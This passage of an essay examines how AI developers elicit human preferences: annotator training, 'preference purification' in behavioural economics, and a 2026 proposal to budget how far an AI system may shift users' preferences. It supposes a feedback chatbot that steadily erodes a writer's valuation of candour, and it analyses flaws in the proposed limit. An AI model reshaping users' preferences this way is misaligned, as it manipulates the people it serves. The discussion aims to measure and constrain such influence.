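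An obvious worry is that this approach fits people to the algorithm, when the algorithm was supposed to learn from people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how a person turns their underlying reward function into a preference, not the reward function itself. This is convincing within their experiments, because they taught every participant what each event in the game was worth. Those rewards were facts about the game, and people could apply them in more than one way.

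The reply can also hold outside games when people have settled values. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying a ticket is still a poor decision. Someone can believe both, and a question about outcomes would bring out the first belief and a question about decisions the second, without changing either. The researchers suggest collecting both kinds of judgment, since each contains information the other lacks.

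But annotators comparing feedback on a short story have no table of points to follow. If they construct a preference from the considerations that a question brings to mind, asking about the writer's next draft partly determines what they prefer. In that case, there may be no underlying reward that the intervention could leave unchanged. Suppose a developer teaches annotators to settle every conflict between candour and kindness in favour of candour. Their choices would become more consistent, the Bradley-Terry model would fit better and the audit's repeat score would rise, even if no annotator had come to value candour more. A good fit after such training is evidence that the training worked, but not that the target is right. The driving experiments cannot show whether teaching created rankings where people had none, because the researchers excluded the answer "can't tell".

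This kind of training is easier to justify if people outside the annotation team have already chosen the rule, for example by the guided method. Annotators then learn to apply it, as exam markers do, and the developer doesn't need to present their labels as personal preferences.

### Can removing errors reveal a true preference?

Many behavioural economists believe that some answers have more authority than others. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes, and try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention and information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this approach preference purification in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They argue that economists who use it assume a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, but don't explain how that agent thinks.

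They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Households that find energy tariffs confusing may buy the same product from a more expensive supplier. Other cases are harder to judge. In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug typically valued it at $7.12 when deciding whether to sell it, while others who chose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The gap looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

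Infante and colleagues imagine a cafeteria customer called Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations, and who knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how enjoyable the cake would be. But there may be no correct formula for weighing health against enjoyment. If there isn't, SuperReasoner can leave the two unranked and take whichever is more prominent without making any error of reasoning, so removing Joe's mistakes would not remove the effect of the display.

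Annotation includes both kinds of case. An annotator who overlooks a factual error is like someone who picks the wrong tariff, and a developer can reasonably correct the label. An annotator who wavers between A and B is more like Joe, and a developer who changed the label would be choosing for them.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman supports purification as a way to measure welfare, but he also denies that sound reasoning must produce a complete ranking. In a reply to him, *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. *The econ within or the econ above* offers a different defence based on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how the person reasons. This defence avoids the inner agent, but it would not be enough to settle Joe's case, because always preferring cake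 and always preferring fruit are equally coherent.

If there is no hidden ranking to recover, perhaps a judgment gets its authority from the way people reached it. Slovic takes roughly this view, and accepts that very different justifications can be equally legitimate if people have thought them through. He also reports the philosopher Douglas MacLean's warning about informed consent, that a doctor whose explanation helps to form a patient's preference cannot simply hand over the decision and disclaim responsibility for it. MacLean thinks doctors need to be more involved, while taking care not to dominate. A developer who writes instructions for thousands of annotators has a similar responsibility and far less contact with the people concerned.

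A good procedure is therefore enough to justify a training target, but other targets could be justified too. One careful group might settle on A and another on B. The developer would still have to choose between them, and should publish the procedure so that users can challenge it.

### Tracking a system's influence on its users

The same problem continues after training. A writer who gets gentle feedback every week may come to expect it, and later ratings will then reflect a taste that the system helped to form. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes that developers include this influence in what they control. In its model, a person's preferences and beliefs and the state of the world all change over time, and they depend on the system's actions and on the design of the interaction, including how the system asks for feedback.

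Kanwal and Tran would let a system try to improve people's well-being only within five constraints. It should not set a person's short-term wants against their longer-term values, leave them regretting the result, or make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open. It should also stay within a limit on how far it changes their preferences.

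To define the budget, they compare a person's expected preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor. If $\theta_t$ is the person's preference state at time $t$ and $d$ measures distance, then

$$\Delta(t)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta(t)\le B,\qquad \Delta(t)\le\delta_{\max}.$$

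Suppose a writer's preference state is the weight they put on candour, which would stay at 0.50 with a human tutor but falls by 0.02 a week with the chatbot. The gap is 0.02 after one week and 0.20 after ten. The ten weekly gaps add up to 1.10, so a budget of $B=1$ would run out in the tenth week. Because the formula adds up the gaps, a lasting change in the first week uses far more of the budget than the same change in the last.

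The limit $\delta_{\max}$ in Kanwal and Tran's formula caps the distance from the baseline, although they describe it as a cap on the speed of change. A slow drift will eventually exceed the limit, while a sudden jump can stay within it if it is small enough. The formula also compares averages. If a system were equally likely to push a writer strongly towards candour or strongly towards kindness, the two effects could cancel out and the system would appear to have no influence. A developer could fix both problems by measuring the change from week to week and comparing whole distributions of preferences instead of averages.

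The baseline is harder to choose because, as Kanwal and Tran acknowledge, comparing a system with no intervention makes little sense when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. They also discuss an earlier criterion from Carroll and colleagues, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction under every reward function. Inaction always meets this criterion, so the criterion would often recommend doing nothing. Kanwal and Tran's proposal is more permissive, but it leaves the baseline, the distance measure and the size of the budget open, and they have not tested it on a real system.

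Nobody can observe $\theta_t$ directly either. To estimate it, a developer has to keep asking people what they prefer, and each question may influence the answer. The developer could randomly assign some writers to the chatbot and others to a human tutor, and ask both groups the same questions every month. Any effect the questions had equally on both groups would cancel out, and the remaining difference would estimate the chatbot's effect on what writers want, relative to the tutor's.
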